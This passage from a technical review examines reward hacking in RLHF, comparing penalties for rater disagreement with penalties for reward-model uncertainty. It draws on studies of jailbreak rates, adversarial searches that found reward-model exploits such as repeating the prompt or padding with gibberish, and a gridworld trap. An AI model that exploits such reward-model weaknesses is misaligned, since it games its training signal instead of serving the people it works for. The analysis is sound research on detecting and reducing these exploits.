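None of these experiments compares the amount of hacking across prompts with different levels of rater disagreement. Miao and colleagues collected some of the necessary data by having humans judge individual hacked answers, but they kept only the consensus. The initial disagreements would have shown whether experts found hacks harder to recognize on some prompts than on others.

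If researchers measured conflict only after training, on pairs of outputs from the trained policy, a prompt could look contested merely because its outputs had become more alike. They would need votes on pairs from the starting policy to learn which prompts divided people before training, and votes comparing new outputs with old ones to detect a fault that all the new outputs share. Raters could agree about a prompt's outputs before training, split almost evenly on pairs of new outputs, and still almost unanimously prefer the old outputs to the new.

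## Whether penalties for disagreement or for unfamiliarity reduce hacking

Developers can lower the reward model scores they distrust, so that the policy gains less by pursuing them. If policies mostly exploit contested labels, lowering the scores of outputs people disagree about should reduce hacking most. Lowering scores where the reward model lacks data should work better if policies mostly exploit unfamiliar outputs.

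Penalties are an imperfect test for two reasons. Any penalty weakens optimization somewhat, as a stronger KL penalty does, so a drop in hacking doesn't prove that the penalty targeted the right outputs. Training also compares outputs only with other outputs for the same prompt. If every answer to the question about gold and silver necklaces divides people equally, subtracting the same amount from all of their scores changes nothing. A penalty for disagreement can therefore show whether policies favour the more divisive answers to a prompt, but not whether they hack most on divisive prompts.

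### Divided opinion and missing data

Suppose that 100 raters compare outputs A and B, and 50 of them prefer A. The best-fitting margin is zero, with a standard error of 0.2, so the true margin probably lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Now suppose that nobody has compared outputs C and D. A reward model may also give them a margin of zero, but no comparisons support that estimate, and 95 percent of people might prefer D.

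Collecting 10,000 votes on A and B would reduce the standard error to 0.02, but people would remain just as divided. The first 100 votes on C and D would remove most of the uncertainty about that pair. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it, and aleatoric if it would remain however much data they collected.

Disagreement among labelers and unfamiliarity need separate measurements. When labelers split evenly between two responses, an ensemble trained on all the votes would largely agree that the two deserve equal scores, so a penalty for disagreement within the ensemble would have little effect on them. A count of split votes would miss responses that nobody voted on. In practice the two measurements overlap, because reward models trained on a few conflicting labels may each memorize different mistakes. Coste and colleagues' ensembles disagreed more when the labels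 were noisy.

### How large a penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from the assumption that an adversary may shift the reward r towards low values, at a cost that grows with the size of the shift. If λ is the weight on the KL penalty, the policy should maximize

effective reward = −λ log(average of exp(−r / λ)),

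where the average runs over the possible values of r. When r follows a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ.

Suppose eight of an ensemble's ten members score an output 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2. The effective reward is 1.06 at λ = 10, −0.46 at λ = 1 and −1.60 at λ = 0.25. It approaches the mean as λ grows and the lowest score as λ shrinks. The simpler formula for normal distributions gives −3.92 at λ = 0.25, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the simpler formula for small ensembles, although with five members the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent.

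A different starting assumption, with no adversary, turns the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus. Assuming an adversary is reasonable when data are missing, because training pushes a policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates. It is harder to justify when people disagree, since the average score may then be correct.

The formula works for either kind of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues hold that the variance is useful only if it reflects missing knowledge. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of formula for differences between people. Its method chooses among candidate responses after training and limits how far the effective reward may fall below the mean. The paper reports less disagreement and fewer very bad outcomes, with competitive average quality. However, the method selects for lower disagreement, so the drop in disagreement is not evidence of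 less hacking.

Unfamiliarity can also be estimated without comparing several reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gets its estimates from either ensembles or prompts to a language model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a distance with the same form as Zhu and colleagues' measure of uncertainty, but compares an output with those of the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning rather than with the labelled pairs. The penalty therefore grows as the policy departs from its original behaviour, whether or not raters have seen similar outputs. It would do little against a hack that the initial policy already produced, such as opening the wrong drawer.

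### Lowering the scores of divisive outputs

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to test a penalty for divided opinion. Raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model's input did not indicate which instruction applied to a pair. The researchers call this missing information "hidden context", a term that also covers a rater's identity and mood.

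Like Zhang and colleagues' distributional models, theirs predict a range of rewards for each response, either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities for several reward levels. To see whether the models noticed the two instructions, the researchers calculated

r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance).

A low r² means that the text of a response leaves much of its reward unexplained. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. The other version gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), but r² also fell when the labels were combined, so that drop is more informative than the absolute values.

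The researchers then tested the reward model on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get harmful responses from a model. Each prompt had one safe and one harmful response, and the jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Risk-averse scoring used the 1st percentile of each predicted range instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A harmful response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 then scores −1.49, below a safe one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores −0.16.

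| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Reward levels, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

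Predicting a range helped only when the scoring used that range. In the version with reward levels, risk-averse scoring cut the jailbreak rate by more than half without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. This is good evidence that penalizing disagreement can correct a reward model's choices where two standards conflict.

The jailbreak result from Siththaranjan and colleagues is weaker evidence about hacking, because the reward models chose between two prepared responses and the researchers trained no policy that could have looked for other weaknesses. The conflict also came from two sets of instructions, not from raters who disagreed about the same pair under the same instructions. Finally, the method aims to measure divided opinion rather than missing data, but a jailbreak prompt may be unlike most of the training prompts, in which case the predicted variance is an extrapolation.

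Conflict can also distort scores in the opposite direction, as in a synthetic experiment from the same paper. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Everyone values options below 0.8 at a. Half of people value options at 0.8 or above at 2a, and the other half value them at zero, so the average value is still a. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary training ranks options by their average chance of beating the others, a rule called the Borda count in voting theory. An option just below 0.8 wins about 90 percent of its comparisons, but the option at 0.8 wins only about 45 percent, although its average value is slightly higher.

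A policy trained on these scores would avoid the contested options rather than exploit them, and a penalty for disagreement would lower their scores further. Conflicting labels can thus lead a reward model to score divisive outputs too low. Merging near-equal scores carries less of this risk, since it removes the incentive to choose one output over the other without penalizing either for being divisive.

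### Searching for outputs the reward model overrates

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for unfamiliar outputs deliberately and trained the reward model to reject them. They trained a separate policy to attack one reward model, the target, with the help of another. For each output that the target scored above the initial policy's average, the attacking policy earned

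target's score − w × other model's score,

with w between 8 and 12. It therefore learned to write outputs that the target liked and the other model strongly disliked.

The attacks exposed different faults in three large reward models. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model favoured responses without punctuation. Human judges found the attacking output worse than the ordinary one in 100 percent of the tested pairs for the Skywork model, 83 percent for the smaller Nemotron model and 79 percent for the larger. Llama 405B, acting as judge, agreed in only 24 percent of the pairs for the smaller Nemotron model, so a study that used it for the gold reward would have missed most of these faults.

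Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 new pairs to the training data, each with an attacking output as the rejected response and an above-average output from the initial policy as the preferred one. They collected no human labels for these pairs. They then retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

They then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies. When a gold reward model supplied the labels, policies trained with the new reward model showed little hacking, although their best gold reward was only slightly higher than with ordinary training. On human preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, and training was more stable than with an ensemble penalty. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, so the improvement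 would not have shown up in the usual accuracy test. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

Of all the remedies, this one gives the strongest support to the view that policies exploit unfamiliar outputs. The runs with a gold reward model had no conflicting labels to repair. In the runs on human data, the votes on disputed pairs did not change, and the benefit came from examples of a kind raters had probably never seen. Bukharin and colleagues did not test whether the same effort spent on disputed pairs would have helped as much.

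A search designed to find the worst failures will find some that ordinary training seldom reaches. In the same study, policies trained against the original reward models for three times as long as was best produced outputs that people judged worse than ordinary ones in only 18 to 24 percent of pairs. Many of these outputs were good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between two reward models signals low quality. Disagreement barely correlated with the gold score among ordinary outputs (−0.05). Among attacking outputs, the correlation was −0.70, partly because the search for them had selected outputs that the second model scored low. The researchers conclude that penalizing disagreement on every output adds noise to training, and that disagreement is informative only when unusually large. If so, an ensemble penalty might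 have a weak effect because disagreement measures unfamiliarity poorly, so a weak result would not show that unfamiliar outputs are harmless.

### Labels where the reward model and the policy conflict

New labels are a more direct remedy for missing data than a penalty, provided that developers know where to collect them. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, collect them where the reward model and the policy "conflict". They use the word for a reward model that favours a response the starting policy seldom writes, or marks down one that it often writes. No rater has to disagree with any other. For each response, they calculate

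conflict = |standardized reward − standardized log-probability|,

standardizing both over several responses to the same prompt. A response that is two standard deviations above average in reward and one below average in log-probability has a conflict score of 3.

Some conflicts occur because the reward model has learned something the policy hasn't. Others come from what the paper calls shared ignorance, where neither model has learned enough to judge. In the safety experiment, the researchers deliberately created such gaps by training the policy on seven of the dataset's 19 categories of harm and a smaller reward model on eight, with one category in common. The reward model gave a high score of 3.9 to harmful advice about toxic waste, which belonged to a category neither model had been trained on.

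They then had a stronger reward model or GPT-4o label the conflicting responses, retrained the original reward model, and trained the policy again. As a control, they labelled the same number of randomly chosen responses. The table shows the average gold reward at the strictest conflict threshold, with labels from the stronger reward model. On the safety task, lower scores mean safer responses.

| Extra labels | Safety (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
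|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random responses | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| High-conflict responses | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Labels on high-conflict responses were more useful than labels on randomly chosen responses at every threshold. But a stricter threshold selects fewer responses, and the control runs, which used the randomly chosen responses, also improved with fewer labels. On the safety task, their score improved from 2.27 at the loosest threshold to −0.64 at the strictest. Having fewer random labels should not help, so something other than the choice of responses affected these scores.

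The conflict measure may also favour long responses. The log-probability of a whole response usually falls as the response grows, so a long answer with a high reward gets a high conflict score even if its content is ordinary. If the reward model overrates length, labelling such answers would help correct that bias, but this has little to do with gaps in knowledge about harm. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues show that the benefit of extra labels depends on where they are added. They did not use human labels or measure whether people would have disagreed about the selected responses.

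### Both penalties on the same agent

Singha compared a penalty for annotator disagreement with one for disagreement within an ensemble, using the same agent in the same environment. The agent moved around a 6-by-6 grid. The goal paid 10, each step cost 0.1, and a trap square paid 4 although entering it was against the true objective. With the main settings, the agent chose actions by

score = estimated value / (1 + ensemble spread + annotator spread).

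The table shows how often the agent entered the trap in the final evaluation.

| Penalty | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| None | 16.2 |
| Annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Ensemble disagreement only | 4 |
| Both | 0 |

At face value, the result favours the penalty for missing data. This is more striking because Singha built the simulated annotators to disagree most at the trap. According to the appendix, one of the three was five times as noisy there as elsewhere, so the typical spread among them was about 0.6 at the trap and 0.2 on other squares. With that spread, the annotator penalty lowers an action's score by roughly 38 percent at the trap and 18 percent elsewhere. A trap with a reward of 4 is still attractive after that reduction, which may be why the annotator penalty left nine visits.

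The combined penalty was also larger than either one alone, so it may have succeeded because of its size and not because it used two signals. A fair comparison would adjust all three penalties until they weakened optimization equally. The agent with both penalties had an average true return of −4.0, exactly what it would get for taking 40 steps without reaching the goal. That is hard to reconcile with its observed return of 9.1, which suggests that it did reach the goal. The trap counts are also inconsistent. For the 10-by-10 grid, Singha reports 10 trap visits with both penalties in one comparison and 274 in another.

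In these runs, disagreement within the ensemble, which reflects missing data, tended to fall as the agent gained experience, while disagreement among the annotators remained high at the trap. A penalty based on ensemble disagreement can therefore fade during training even though the reward is still wrong, whereas one based on annotator disagreement lasts as long as people stay divided.

None of the language-model experiments above compares the two penalties on one policy with labels from real raters. Such an experiment would need several votes per pair to measure divided opinion and an ensemble to measure missing data. Researchers would tune the penalties so that the policy moved equally far from its starting point under both, then measure the gap between proxy and gold gains separately for divisive and unfamiliar outputs. Singha's grid can't replace this experiment, because real people may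 agree about a trap.

### Errors that neither penalty detects

Neither penalty works when raters share a mistake about a familiar kind of output, because the raters' votes then largely agree with one another, and so do the ensemble's scores. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their search, which misses a bad response if all the reward models score it highly.

Penalties can even make training favour an error that raters share, because they lower the scores of competing outputs. Suppose a careful answer divides raters and has a mean reward of 1.2 with a variance of 1, while a confident but wrong answer pleases nearly all of them and has a mean of 1.0 with a variance of 0.04. The careful answer scores higher without a penalty. With Hahami and colleagues' formula for normal distributions and λ = 1, its score falls to 0.70 and the wrong answer's falls only to 0.98, so training favours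 the wrong answer.
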